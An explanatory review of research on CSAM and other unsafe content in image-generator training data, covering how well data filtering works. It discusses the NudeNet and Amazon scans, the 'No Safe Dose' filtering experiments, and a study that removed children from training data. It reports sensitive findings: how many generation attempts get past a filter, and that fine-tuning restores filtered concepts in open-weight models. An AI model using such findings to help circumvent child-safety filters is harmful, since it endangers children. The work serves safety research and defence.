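Abuse images have also turned up in data used to build filters. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports on NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. Image matching and manual review found nearly 680 images that the charity knows or suspects are abuse images or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 show victims the charity could identify or already knew.

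That is about one image in a thousand, compared with fewer than one in two million for the matches in LAION-5B. A higher rate is unsurprising, because NudeNet's makers set out to collect nudity and took much of it from adult websites. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019, and the charity found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. The charity looked only for material it already knew about, so its count of images is probably too low as well.

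Filters can also remove material by mistake. In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of images and videos from the public web before training its models. It removed 1,098,047 that seemed to match known CSAM and reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). After human review, Amazon confirmed 4,376 of the reports and retracted the rest as false positives.

The scan's precision was therefore 0.4%, even though it used hashes of known images. A company spokesperson had already said that Amazon deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Such a threshold is reasonable for cleaning data, because if Amazon scanned at least two billion items, it lost no more than about one harmless item in 1,800. But the original figure was useless as a measure of how much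 CSAM the data contained.

NCMEC's reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked both for AI-generated images and for real images in training data. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how the press and a Senate press release took Amazon's reports as evidence of large numbers of AI-generated abuse images, although none of those reports concerned such images.

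Other companies find such material too. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 12,000 further reports in 2025 of CSAM that companies said they had found in training data. That number is hard to reconcile with the "handful" that an NCMEC official mentioned to Bloomberg. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had found and reported potential CSAM in their training data. Anthropic said it searches its data but has not reported any, and Meta would not say whether it had found any. A lawsuit alleges that xAI trained its chatbot Grok on CSAM, according to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026).

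Apart from Amazon's scan, these audits cover still images. LAION's newest collection, LAION-BVD, lists 1.3 billion video addresses from Common Crawl and includes 80 million downloaded videos, which total 13.5 million hours. LAION (2026) warns that the collection may contain biases and stereotypes that models will inherit.

### From what is in the data to what a model learns

A confirmed match proves that an image was in the dataset, but not that a particular model trained on it, because developers often use only part of a dataset. Stability AI, which funded LAION-5B, told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered subset. Google said that no version of Imagen after the first research model had used LAION data.

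Even when a model did train on the images counted in an audit, the count is a poor guide to their effect. Thiel argues that the CSAM in LAION-5B did not necessarily add much to what a model could already produce by combining concepts, but that it likely had some influence. He is particularly concerned about repeated copies, which reinforce images of specific victims.

Duplicates are common in these datasets. Birhane and colleagues cite an estimate that 700 million pairs in LAION-2B-en, nearly 30%, are duplicates. They also cite research in which image generators reproduced training pictures that appeared many times. A thousand copies of one picture could therefore affect a model quite differently from a thousand separate pictures, even though both add a thousand to a simple count.

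Researchers can measure the effect of legal images of nudity and violence by training models with and without them, but they can't lawfully collect abuse images for such a comparison.

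## Does a model trained on filtered data produce less explicit and violent imagery?

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran this experiment with legal images, training the same image generator several times on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures. When they removed every picture that a safety classifier had flagged, the share of the model's output that was unsafe fell from 20.6% to 16.6%, so about four-fifths of the unsafe output remained. Most of the test prompts were attempts to get unsafe pictures, so neither figure describes everyday use.

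### How the experiment worked

The generator, PRX, has 1.2 billion parameters and uses a frozen language model called T5-Gemma as its text encoder. Friedrich and colleagues trained it on 7.94 million captioned images from three public collections. The images are all synthetic, most of them generated by FLUX and some by Midjourney. LlavaGuard, a policy-based classifier that Helff, Friedrich and others built earlier, flagged about 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe.

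The team made seven datasets from this collection. One left out all the flagged images. Two others repeated flagged images until they made up 5% and 9.6% of the data, and three were smaller samples. Everything else stayed the same, including the number of training steps.

Each finished model then generated 10,000 images from 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, 1,000 for each of LlavaGuard's nine categories of unsafe content.

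LlavaGuard both filtered the training data and classified the results, which could exaggerate the effect, since a model trained without the images LlavaGuard flags may avoid only the kinds of content LlavaGuard detects well. But three other classifiers also measured a drop in the unsafe rate after filtering, from 11.0% to 9.2% with Meta's LlamaGuard, from 22.9% to 19.3% with Google's ShieldGemma, and from 12.0% to 9.2% with the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion.

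Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, the company that makes FLUX, and the company supplied some of the computing power.

### How much the unsafe rate changed

| Images in the dataset | Unsafe images | Unsafe share of the data | Model's unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million (as collected) | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000, with repeats | 5% | 25.5% |
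| 8.64 million | 829,000, with repeats | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

The first two rows are the fairest test of filtering because they compare a realistic unfiltered dataset with the same dataset after filtering. The 5% and 9.6% datasets contain many duplicates. The team also added equal numbers of images from each category, so rare kinds of unsafe image became more common.

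The unsafe rate rises quickly at first as the share of unsafe training images grows, then levels off. Raising that share from zero to 1.2% adds four points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% adds less than one. In a further run, Friedrich and colleagues removed only half of the unsafe images, leaving 0.6%. On a subset of 4,000 prompts, the unsafe rate was 20.0% with all the unsafe images, 18.4% with half of them and 15.6% with none. A filter with a recall of 50% would therefore have given somewhat less than half the benefit of removing every unsafe image. The differences are small, though, and each rate has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

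Results vary between training runs, so the team trained five models on the unfiltered data and five on the filtered data, each from a different random start, and generated five sets of pictures with each. The unsafe rate averaged 21.8% for the unfiltered models and 17.7% for the filtered ones, about the same gap as before. But the filtered models were much less consistent, with individual results from 11.4% to 20.1%. For both groups, the first row and first column of the published table contain the same five numbers, which looks like a copying error. The results of a later retraining from two random starts are more reassuring. The filtered models scored 15.6% both times, and the unfiltered ones scored 20.0% and 19.7%.

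Model size made little difference within the range the team tested. A version with 3.6 billion parameters scored 16.3% when trained on filtered data and 19.7% when trained on unfiltered data.

### The share of unsafe images matters more than their number

In the four large datasets, the number of unsafe images and their share rise together, so those results can't show which one matters. Friedrich and colleagues therefore put 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of one million. The model's unsafe rate was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% when the same images were spread among eight million. The reverse comparison also suggests that the share matters. Keeping the share at 1.2% while cutting the dataset from eight million images to one million removed seven-eighths of the unsafe images but hardly changed the rate. The rate did rise when the dataset shrank to 100,000 images, perhaps because so little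 data makes a worse model in general.

The higher unsafe rate with the smaller dataset could come from repeating the unsafe images more often. Every model trained for 100,000 steps of 256 images, or 25.6 million images counting repeats. That is about three passes through eight million images, or about 26 passes through one million. The 96,000 unsafe images therefore accounted for about 310,000 training examples with the large dataset and 2.5 million with the small one.

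To check, Friedrich and colleagues trained the model with 0.6% unsafe images in its data for twice as long. Its unsafe rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, although it had now been trained on unsafe images about 310,000 times, as often as the standard unfiltered model. The unfiltered model's rate was 20.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. This was a single training run, but doubling the model's exposure to unsafe images clearly did not have a large effect. Friedrich and colleagues limit their conclusion to models with the same training budget.

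If the result holds for larger datasets, a developer whose dataset grows tenfold can keep the same filter and expect about the same unsafe rate, even though ten times as many unsafe images get through. An audit's count of explicit images would also be hard to interpret without the size of the dataset. But the experiment used at most eight million images, far fewer than LAION-5B contains. It also measured general tendencies, so it doesn't address Thiel's concern that many copies of one picture could teach a model to reproduce a particular victim.

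### Ordinary prompts and adversarial prompts

With ordinary prompts, a classifier flagged 5 to 15 out of 1,000 pictures from each model as unsafe, whatever the model's training data. Friedrich and colleagues attribute these flags to classifier error. Filtering made a difference only with adversarial prompts, where it lowered the unsafe rate from 22.8% to 18.3%.

In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, filtering the original dataset reduced the share of unsafe output by 4.5 points, or a fifth. They put the benefit at about ten points because they compare the filtered model with one trained on 5% unsafe images, most of which were duplicates the team had added. Their claim of a 17-fold "amplification", from 1.2% unsafe data to 20.6% unsafe output, is misleading because nine in ten prompts were meant to produce unsafe pictures, and the model reached 16.6% even when its training data contained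 no flagged images.

"Adversarial" may also overstate how much effort these prompts needed. Many came from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and pictures, so they partly reflect what real users ask for. People can also get nudity without asking for it. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) shows prompts that led all the models it illustrates to produce nudity, though the prompts neither mention nor imply it. A thousand harmless prompts are too few to reliably measure how often this happens.

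### Nudity responds to filtering more than violence does

The unsafe rate combines nine kinds of content, and filtering did not affect them equally. This table breaks down the rates by category, as percentages of all 10,000 pictures:

| Category | No unsafe data | 1.2% (as collected) | 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 2.71 | 4.54 | 5.07 |
| Sexual content | 2.39 | 3.20 | 3.88 |
| Violence | 4.98 | 5.47 | 7.11 |
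| Weapons or drugs | 2.92 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
| Animal cruelty | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.99 |
| Disasters | 1.40 | 1.31 | 2.29 |
| Hate | 0.57 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Criminal planning | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Self-harm | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

Filtering the original dataset cut nudity by 40% and sexual content by 25%. These two reductions account for about two-thirds of the total improvement. Violence fell by only 9%, which could be chance given the number of pictures. The last column shows that violent training images do have an effect when there are enough of them. But for a dataset with an ordinary amount of violence, the experiment supports the claim in *Imagen Video* much better for explicit content than for violent content.

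Weapons and drugs were the most common category of unsafe training images, but not the one with the largest effect on the model's output. They made up 37.5% of the flagged images, yet removing all the flagged images lowered that category in the output by only 0.8 points. Friedrich and colleagues recommend that developers choose what to filter by its effect on the output rather than its frequency in the data.

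Across the seven datasets, the amount of hateful and self-harm imagery the models produced showed no consistent relationship with the share of unsafe training data. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what nudity looks like, whereas hatefulness depends on context, which the model may get from its text encoder. Another possible explanation is that the original dataset had only about 3,000 images flagged for hate and 200 for self-harm, so removing them could not change much. Such outputs were also rare, with the filtered model producing only 23 self-harm pictures in the whole test. These numbers are too small to show that filtering doesn't work on such content.

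### What remains when the unsafe images are gone

A model trained without any flagged images still produces unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time in the test. Friedrich and colleagues tested several explanations for this by changing one part of the experiment at a time.

One possible explanation is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues retrained the model using only images that all four classifiers considered safe, which meant discarding another 14.7% of the data. The unsafe rate fell to 13.6%, so missed images explain some of the remaining unsafe output, but probably not most. They also point out that only 1.0% of the images LlavaGuard had passed were flagged by at least two of the three other classifiers, and say this is far too little to explain the output. That argument is weaker than the retraining result, because their own experiment shows that 1.2% unsafe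 data can add four points to the unsafe rate.

Synthetic training pictures don't seem to be to blame, because the rate rose to 23.1% when the model was trained on 1.49 million real photographs that LlavaGuard had passed. That is higher than with the unfiltered synthetic images. The smaller dataset doesn't explain the rise, because an even smaller filtered synthetic dataset, of 769,000 images, gave 15.3%. A model may learn more about bodies, injuries and weapons from real photographs, even when each picture is acceptable. Real photographs may also make the output realistic enough for a classifier to recognise what it shows.

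This result limits how far the main experiment applies to commercial models, which learn largely from real pictures. Friedrich and colleagues don't report a matching model trained on unfiltered photographs, so the benefit of filtering real photographs could be larger or smaller than four points.

The text encoder makes a bigger difference. The team retrained the generator with CLIP's text encoder and with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained to suppress unsafe concepts.

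| Text encoder | Unsafe rate, filtered data | Unsafe rate, unfiltered data |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

In this test, filtering lowers the rate by three to four points with every encoder, but replacing CLIP with SafeCLIP lowers it by more than five. SafeCLIP with unfiltered data also does better than CLIP with filtered data. Developers have to choose the encoder early, because the generator learns to work with a particular one and can't easily switch later.

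In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the remaining 16.6% to the text encoder. They dropped that explanation in the current version after an experiment with T5-Gemma. They calculated the average difference between its encodings of 400 unsafe prompts and 400 safe ones, then removed that difference from the encoded prompts before generating pictures. The unsafe rate did not fall (15.6% before and 16.8% after). This rules out only the simplest way an encoder could carry unsafe meaning, and SafeCLIP's results show that the encoder matters somehow. Friedrich and colleagues now think the image network itself combines harmless things it has learned into unsafe pictures. They reached this conclusion by eliminating other explanations and have not tested it directly.

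The definition of "unsafe" also explains part of the remainder. Nudity and sexual content make up less than a third of the 16.6%, and violence slightly less than a third. The rest includes weapons, drugs and disasters. No plausible filter would stop a model from learning what a rifle or a burning building looks like. The figure also depends on the classifier, ranging from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four for the same filtered model.

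Some of the generated pictures flagged as unsafe may just be badly drawn. A quarter of the way through training, the model trained on no flagged images had an unsafe rate of 29% to 34%, depending on the random start, and this rate roughly halved by the end. It's more likely that LlavaGuard misclassified malformed figures as unsafe than that the model had learned more about violence and nudity early on. In a later test, Friedrich and colleagues found that distorted pictures triggered LlavaGuard.

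For these reasons, 16.6% is best read as a score on a particular test. But the remaining risk is spread across many prompts. When the team ran 256 prompts 16 times each through the filtered model, 57% never gave an unsafe picture, 2% always did, and about 40% did so some of the time. A user who kept trying would therefore get an unsafe picture from more than four in ten of these prompts.

These experiments can't show how much CSAM a filter must remove to stop a model from learning to produce it, because researchers can't lawfully use CSAM in them. *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) lists as an open question whether removing 99.9% of these images would be enough.

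### Whether filtering made the pictures worse

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of image quality from filtering. They had each model illustrate 30,000 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and calculated three scores. FID, which measures how much the generated pictures differ statistically from real ones (lower is better), was 28.1 with filtering and 27.9 without. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, was 0.261 with filtering and 0.260 without. ImageReward, which predicts how much people would like a picture, was −1.23 with filtering and −1.19 without. None of the scores got steadily better or worse as the share of unsafe data changed.

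However, this filter removed only 1.2% of the data, about a quarter of the share that OpenAI's filter for DALL·E 2 removed. A specific weakness, such as poorly drawn bodies, can also have little effect on average scores if most of the captions are about something else.

### Fine-tuning on harmless pictures undoes much of the benefit

Developers usually fine-tune a model on attractive pictures before releasing it, and users often fine-tune open-weight models again. Friedrich and colleagues tested the effect by fine-tuning a filtered and an unfiltered model on Alchemist, a set of about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers labelled safe. The filtered model's unsafe rate rose by 8.7 points, from 16.6% to 25.3%, and the unfiltered model's rose by 6.0 points, from 20.6% to 26.6%.

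After fine-tuning on harmless pictures, the filtered model's advantage over the model trained on the dataset as collected shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3, so fine-tuning removed about two-thirds of what filtering had achieved. Friedrich and colleagues describe a smaller loss, using the comparison with the most contaminated model, where the advantage fell from 9.8 points to 6.9. But few developers would start with a dataset that is 9.6% unsafe, as that model's was.

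The original fine-tuning was extreme, using each picture about 1,600 times. A much shorter version, which used each picture about 80 times, raised the rate by the same 8.7 points. With SafeCLIP as the encoder, the rate rose from 9.2% to 18.6%, still below the T5-Gemma model's 24.5%.

*Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) and *SPQR* (2025) report that harmless fine-tuning can also bring back unsafe content in models whose developers had suppressed it after training. Those models had already learned the content, so fine-tuning could uncover it again. The filtered model had seen no flagged images, so its result must have another cause. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the model more capable and its pictures more realistic, which would raise the measured rate of unsafe content however safe the fine-tuning images are. They haven't tested that explanation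 separately.

### Released models with and without filtering

Before *No Safe Dose*, the best evidence came from Stable Diffusion. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 were trained on data that Stability AI had not filtered for nudity, and versions 2.0 and 2.1 on filtered data. Brack and colleagues tested all four on about 4,700 prompts from real users, chosen because they were unusually likely to produce inappropriate images. For the sexual prompts, the share of inappropriate images was 29% with both older versions, 23% with 2.0 and 22% with 2.1. Across all categories, it fell only from 38% with the older versions to 36% with 2.0 and 35% with 2.1.

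Other researchers ran a nudity detector on pictures from the same set of prompts. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) reports 295 detections of exposed female breasts for version 1.4 and 154 for 2.1. Detections of female genitalia fell from 23 to 14, and detections of male genitalia stayed at 6. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reports a total of 376 detections of explicit content for version 1.4 and 197 for 2.1.

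In all three comparisons, the filtered versions produce less nudity, but this doesn't show that the filter was responsible, because Stability AI changed the text encoder at the same time. Brack and colleagues also tested MultiFusion, which combines the image network of version 1.4 with a different encoder. Its rate for sexual prompts was 22%, the same as version 2.1's, even without the filter, which shows how much the encoder could matter. Version 2.0 also scored slightly worse than 2.1, although its training data had been filtered more strictly.

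In 2021, OpenAI used a much broader filter for a small public version of its image generator GLIDE, removing pictures of people from the training data, along with many images of violent objects and hate symbols. *GLIDE* (2021) reports that OpenAI tuned the filter to miss fewer than 1% of the pictures of people. Testers using adversarial prompts never got a recognisable human from the model.

This filter succeeded more completely than anything in *No Safe Dose*, probably because people are easy to recognise and it could remove nearly every image that showed one. It also made the model useless for drawing people, which few commercial developers would accept. The protection also depended on the rest of the system. When OpenAI steered the model with a public version of CLIP that had learned from unfiltered data, the model produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery.

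OpenAI also trained an unfiltered model of the same size, but used it to compare image quality, not to measure unsafe output. It later used paired models for DALL·E 2 mainly to study the filter's side effects.

### Why newer models can look less safe

Friedrich and colleagues also ran their prompts through 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The rate of unsafe outputs rose by about six percentage points a year. Nudity stayed roughly flat, while hate and self-harm rose most steeply. This would fit with developers filtering out sexual content and paying less attention to the rest, but most of them don't disclose enough about their data for anyone to check.

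Friedrich and colleagues warn that the trend does not prove developers have become careless. Newer models follow prompts better and produce more realistic images, which raises the measured rate even if the training data is no worse. Developers also have different aims. A developer that focuses on CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual pictures of people made or shared without their consent, can succeed at that and still score badly on a test with nine categories.

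The second point is reasonable, but it also suits Friedrich's employer, Black Forest Labs, whose FLUX models are among the 17. The company's *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) describes steps to filter harmful and illegal content from training data but gives no error rates. Black Forest Labs (2026) separately reports that targeted safety measures applied after training cut "vulnerabilities" by 77% to 98% before release. It discusses these measures mainly in connection with CSAM and NCII.

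Other tests found that later Stable Diffusion models produced a smaller share of unsafe images. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used 1,334 prompts and found average unsafe rates of 20.9% for version 1.5, 14.4% for version 2.1 and 11.3% for the later XL. Of the Stable Diffusion models and variants tested in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024), the newest, version 3, was also the safest, though nearly half of its pictures were unsafe. These results don't necessarily contradict the wider trend, because Wu and colleagues' prompts were mostly sexual, and nudity is the category that stayed flat across the 17 models.

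There is good evidence that a model's ability to understand prompts affects these scores. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five models that combine a language model and an image generator. The Stable Diffusion models had lower unsafe rates. But given 50 crude, complicated prompts from the web forum 4chan, they garbled 80% and 66% of their pictures, while the other models garbled at most 4.5%. The classifier counted 99.4% of the garbled pictures as safe. The Stable Diffusion models did about as badly when the team replaced the offensive words with harmless ones, so they were failing to understand the prompts rather than refusing them.

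Leng and colleagues translated a set of unsafe prompts into Chinese. Both Stable Diffusion models scored 0%, the best possible score, because they couldn't follow the instructions.

Garbled pictures lowered the unsafe rate in this test, whereas malformed ones probably raised it early in Friedrich and colleagues' training runs. The two teams used different classifiers, and a classifier trained on ordinary photographs can wrongly label an incoherent picture as either safe or unsafe. Comparisons between models of equal quality, such as the filtered and unfiltered versions of PRX, are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between products from different years.

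No experiment appears to have trained the same video model with and without filtering. *VMDT* (2025) tested four open-source video generators and one closed one with harmful prompts, then with versions of those prompts reworded into more complicated scenes. The generators had more trouble producing the intended harmful videos from the reworded prompts, which *VMDT* attributes to limited ability rather than better safety.

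## Can a filtered model still combine what is left into what was removed?

A text-to-image model can draw scenes that appear in none of its training pictures by combining things it learned separately. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) shows one diffusion model's outputs for prompts outside its training data, including a cow jumping over a candlestick. Only two training captions contained both "cow" and "candlestick", and neither described such a scene.

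This ability is a problem for data filtering because a model may still be able to assemble a forbidden combination from its parts after a developer deletes every picture of it. That may explain why the model Friedrich and colleagues trained without any flagged images still produced some unsafe pictures.

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) tracked how a diffusion model trained on simple artificial images learned to combine what it had seen. The model first memorised its training images, then learned to produce combinations that differed slightly from them, and later ones that differed more. Its success with a new combination depended on the product of its success rates on the individual parts. If a model gets each of two parts right half the time, it gets both right about a quarter of the time, but at 90% each it gets both right 81% of the time. The ability to combine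 can therefore seem to appear suddenly.

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that training on a wider range of combinations helps a model produce unseen ones more than training on more images does. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) studied image and video generators. In one test, models trained on portraits showing four of the eight possible combinations of gender, hair colour and smile were asked to generate the other four. Success was associated with a continuous training objective, such as the one diffusion uses, and with labels that fully describe the attributes being combined.

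Commercial generators probably have both advantages. They learn from very varied web data, and developers increasingly use machine-written, detailed captions to make models follow prompts better. These captions may also make it easier for a model to assemble something the developer removed from the training data.

These studies mostly test new combinations of familiar parts. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) found evidence that a trained diffusion model already encodes unseen combinations, but lists this reliance on familiar parts as a limitation of its tests. Filtering that removes one of the parts altogether is different and more drastic.

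### Why child-safety groups want two kinds of legal image kept apart

US law defines CSAM as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. Ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography are both common on the web, so a dataset without a single abuse image can still teach a model both parts of that definition. Removing known CSAM is still important because it keeps a model from reproducing pictures of real victims, but it leaves both parts in the data.

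Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the non-profit All Tech Is Human and several companies, therefore asks developers not only to remove CSAM but also to address the risk of having depictions of children and adult sexual content in the same image, video or audio training data. It specifically asks developers of open-source models to make "best efforts" not to train on both. It also recommends that developers of tools that make people look younger leave adult sexual content out of the training data.

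Thorn rates the expected impact of this separation as "significant", its higher grade. The evidence was thin at the time because both studies Thorn cites in support used artificial tasks, one with images and one with text models. Thorn acknowledges in a footnote that researchers don't yet know when and how models combine what they have learned.

Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI were among the companies that joined the initiative (Polgar, 2024, *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*). The commitments printed in Thorn's *Three-Month Report Card* (2024) state that some models can combine adult sexual content with non-sexual pictures of children. But Ana-Maria Crețu, a computer scientist at the German research centre CISPA, notes that many companies publicly support such recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how well these work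 (Koltermann, 2026, *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*).

A developer can keep a model from learning both children and sexually explicit content by removing either one from the training data. Crețu and colleagues tested removing children in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (published December 2025, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026). They chose children because "person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Their definition covers photographs, paintings and other fictional depictions, even if only part of a child's body is visible.

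### How many pictures of children a filter misses

Crețu and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of detecting children. Their main test used about 10,000 captioned pictures of people from the public web dataset CC3M, and 1,675 of the pictures showed a child. The table gives some of the results.

| What the detector used | Children caught | Other pictures wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
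| The word "child" or "children" in the caption | 10.6% | 0.3% | 88.1% |
| A language model reading the caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| A vision-language model looking at the picture | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| Picture and caption, with a language model | 91.7% | 17.5% | 51.6% |
| Picture and caption, with a long word list | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |

Captions alone are a poor way to find pictures of children, since only about one in ten such pictures has "child" or "children" in its caption. Adding captions to image detection still helps, because each method catches some children that the other misses.

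The detector with the highest recall caught 2.2 percentage points more of the pictures of children than the next one in the table, but wrongly flagged twice as many other pictures. This was partly because its word list also matched parts of words, so "brat" flagged every caption containing "celebration".

The 35% applies to pictures of people. More than half of the pictures in CC3M show no people, and the detector makes fewer mistakes on those. It removed 27.2% of the whole dataset, although only about 7% of the pictures showed a child. By these figures, the detector wrongly removed about 22% of the pictures without children, and roughly three-quarters of the pictures it removed showed no child.

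The second dataset was LAION-Face, a part of LAION-400M in which every picture contains a detected face. The best detector on this dataset caught 92.4% of the children, but labelling all 34.3 million pictures with it would have taken an estimated 11,920 days. Crețu and colleagues instead used the same filter as on CC3M, which caught 87.3% of the children in LAION-Face and still took nine days on eight data-centre GPUs.

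The filter left an estimated 9,800 or more pictures of children in CC3M (about 0.6% of the remaining pictures) and an estimated 519,000 in LAION-Face (about 2.1%).

### What the filtered models could still draw

Crețu and colleagues used "a child wearing glasses" as a lawful stand-in for CSAM, with glasses representing sexual content. Like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether they look like a child, but they raise no ethical concern.

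The team trained one model on each full dataset and a matching one on each filtered dataset. People recruited online rated the generated pictures on a seven-point scale, from very confident that there was no child wearing glasses to very confident that there was one. A rating counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child wearing glasses. At least three people rated every picture.

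The average success rate, r, is the chance that one picture shows the target. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Crețu and colleagues report the smallest number of attempts, n, for which the chance of at least one success reaches 95%. If the success rate per attempt, r, is 23%, that chance is 1 − 0.77¹¹, or 94.4%, after 11 attempts and 95.7% after 12, so the reported number would be 12.

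| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Children left in the filtered data | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Attempts needed after filtering | 12 | 9 |
| Average perceived age, unfiltered model | 7.6 years | 7.4 years |
| Average perceived age, filtered model | 15.0 years | 15.4 years |

According to Koltermann, filtering adds up to ten attempts compared with the unfiltered baseline. If that figure refers to the filtered model that needed 12, the unfiltered model needed about two, so at least 78% of its pictures were successes. Filtering would then have cut the success rate to about 23%. That is a large reduction for a single picture, but generating a picture takes seconds, so filtering would delay a determined user by about a minute.

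Among the pictures that counted as successes, the people also looked about seven years older after filtering, even when the analysis allowed for differences in style and image quality. The filtered models were mostly drawing teenagers where the unfiltered ones drew young children. One likely reason is that detectors miss a sixteen-year-old more often than a toddler, which would leave mainly older children in the data, though Crețu and colleagues don't test this. A 15-year-old is still legally a child, so the change doesn't make the filter a success, but the number of attempts alone understates the filter's effect.

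### How much this proves about CSAM

Crețu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. The conclusion about closed models follows fairly directly from the attempts. But the experiment mainly tests an imperfect filter. Thousands of children remained in the training data, and some of them may have been wearing glasses. If so, the model had already seen the combination it was supposed to produce without examples.

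To find out what perfect filtering would do, the team also tested an older Stable Diffusion model with a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained, and so was wholly absent from its training data. No prompt they tried produced the character. Further training restored removed concepts and also enabled the model to generate this character.

The prompting result suggests that complete removal can work as long as nobody alters the model, but it may overstate how well filtering works. A model is unlikely to guess the particular design of a new cartoon character, whereas age is continuous, and a model that has learned to draw eighteen-year-olds is already close to the boundary between adults and minors.

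Glasses are also a much simpler addition than sexual content. They change a small part of the face, and most of the generated pictures showed faces, with clothed bodies if any. A small model might be able to add glasses but fail to generate a scene with several bodies. Crețu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's abilities may differ between the two, and that a more complex stand-in might require training on larger datasets. Thorn suggests a different lawful test, which involves checking separately whether a model can draw children and whether it can produce adult sexual content. A model that does both well and is good at combining concepts may also be able to produce CSAM. Unlike the glasses test, this one examines the relevant concepts, but it infers the model's ability to combine them instead of observing it.

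Glasses stayed in the training data throughout, so the experiment corresponds to a developer who removes children and keeps all the pornography. But the commercial developers who describe their filters mostly remove sexual content and keep children. A developer could also remove some of both. If a model's success with a combination depends on the product of its success with each part, as it did with the artificial images, then weakening both parts should help more than weakening either one. Nobody appears to have tested this on photographs.

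The effect of dataset size is harder to judge. The training sets had 2.3 million and 34.3 million pictures, compared with billions for the largest commercial models. Crețu and colleagues argue that more data would make the target easier to produce, since the same filter would miss more pictures of children, and they take the drop from 12 attempts on CC3M to nine on LAION-Face as confirmation. But any of three other differences between the datasets could explain that drop. In LAION-Face, the filter missed twice as large a share of the pictures of children, such pictures made up more than three times as large a share of what was left, and every picture contains a face.

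Friedrich and colleagues found that the share of unsafe images matters more than their number. This also counts against the argument, because a larger dataset with the same filter and the same mix of pictures keeps the same share of images of children. However, a larger dataset usually contains more kinds of scene, and that variety helps a model combine concepts. So the direction Crețu and colleagues predict is plausible, but their comparison can't confirm it.

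The results also depend on human raters, who sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a child wearing glasses. The filtered models' successes typically showed a person of about 15, an age at which it is especially hard to judge whether someone is a child. Requiring raters to be more than "slightly confident" would have raised the number of attempts needed. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but a user who learns from failures would need fewer.

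There is no agreed number of attempts that would count as safe. Crețu and colleagues propose that a developer choose a period, such as 20 years, and check whether producing the target would take at least that long; twelve attempts would take far less.

The study tested filtering on its own, but a closed service has other defences. Suppose an output filter blocks 95% of the target pictures, whichever model they come from. With an unfiltered model that succeeds 78% of the time, a user would need about 75 attempts for a 95% chance of getting one through. With a filtered model that succeeds 23% of the time, the user would need about 260. The extra attempts give the service's owner more chances to notice and close the account, although Crețu and colleagues point out that such users may have several accounts. There is no comparable safeguard for an open-weight model that someone runs at home.

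### What happened to playgrounds and mothers

Removing children from the training data also changed pictures of people and places that often appear with them. Crețu and colleagues generated 50 pictures for each of three one-word prompts, "playground", "mother" and "woman", and had people rate them.

Filtering LAION-Face made "playground" much harder to draw. Raters' confidence that an image showed a playground fell by 2.3 points on the seven-point scale. Filtering CC3M made no significant difference, probably because so many of its pictures show no people. Every picture in LAION-Face has a face in it, so playgrounds without children must be rare there.

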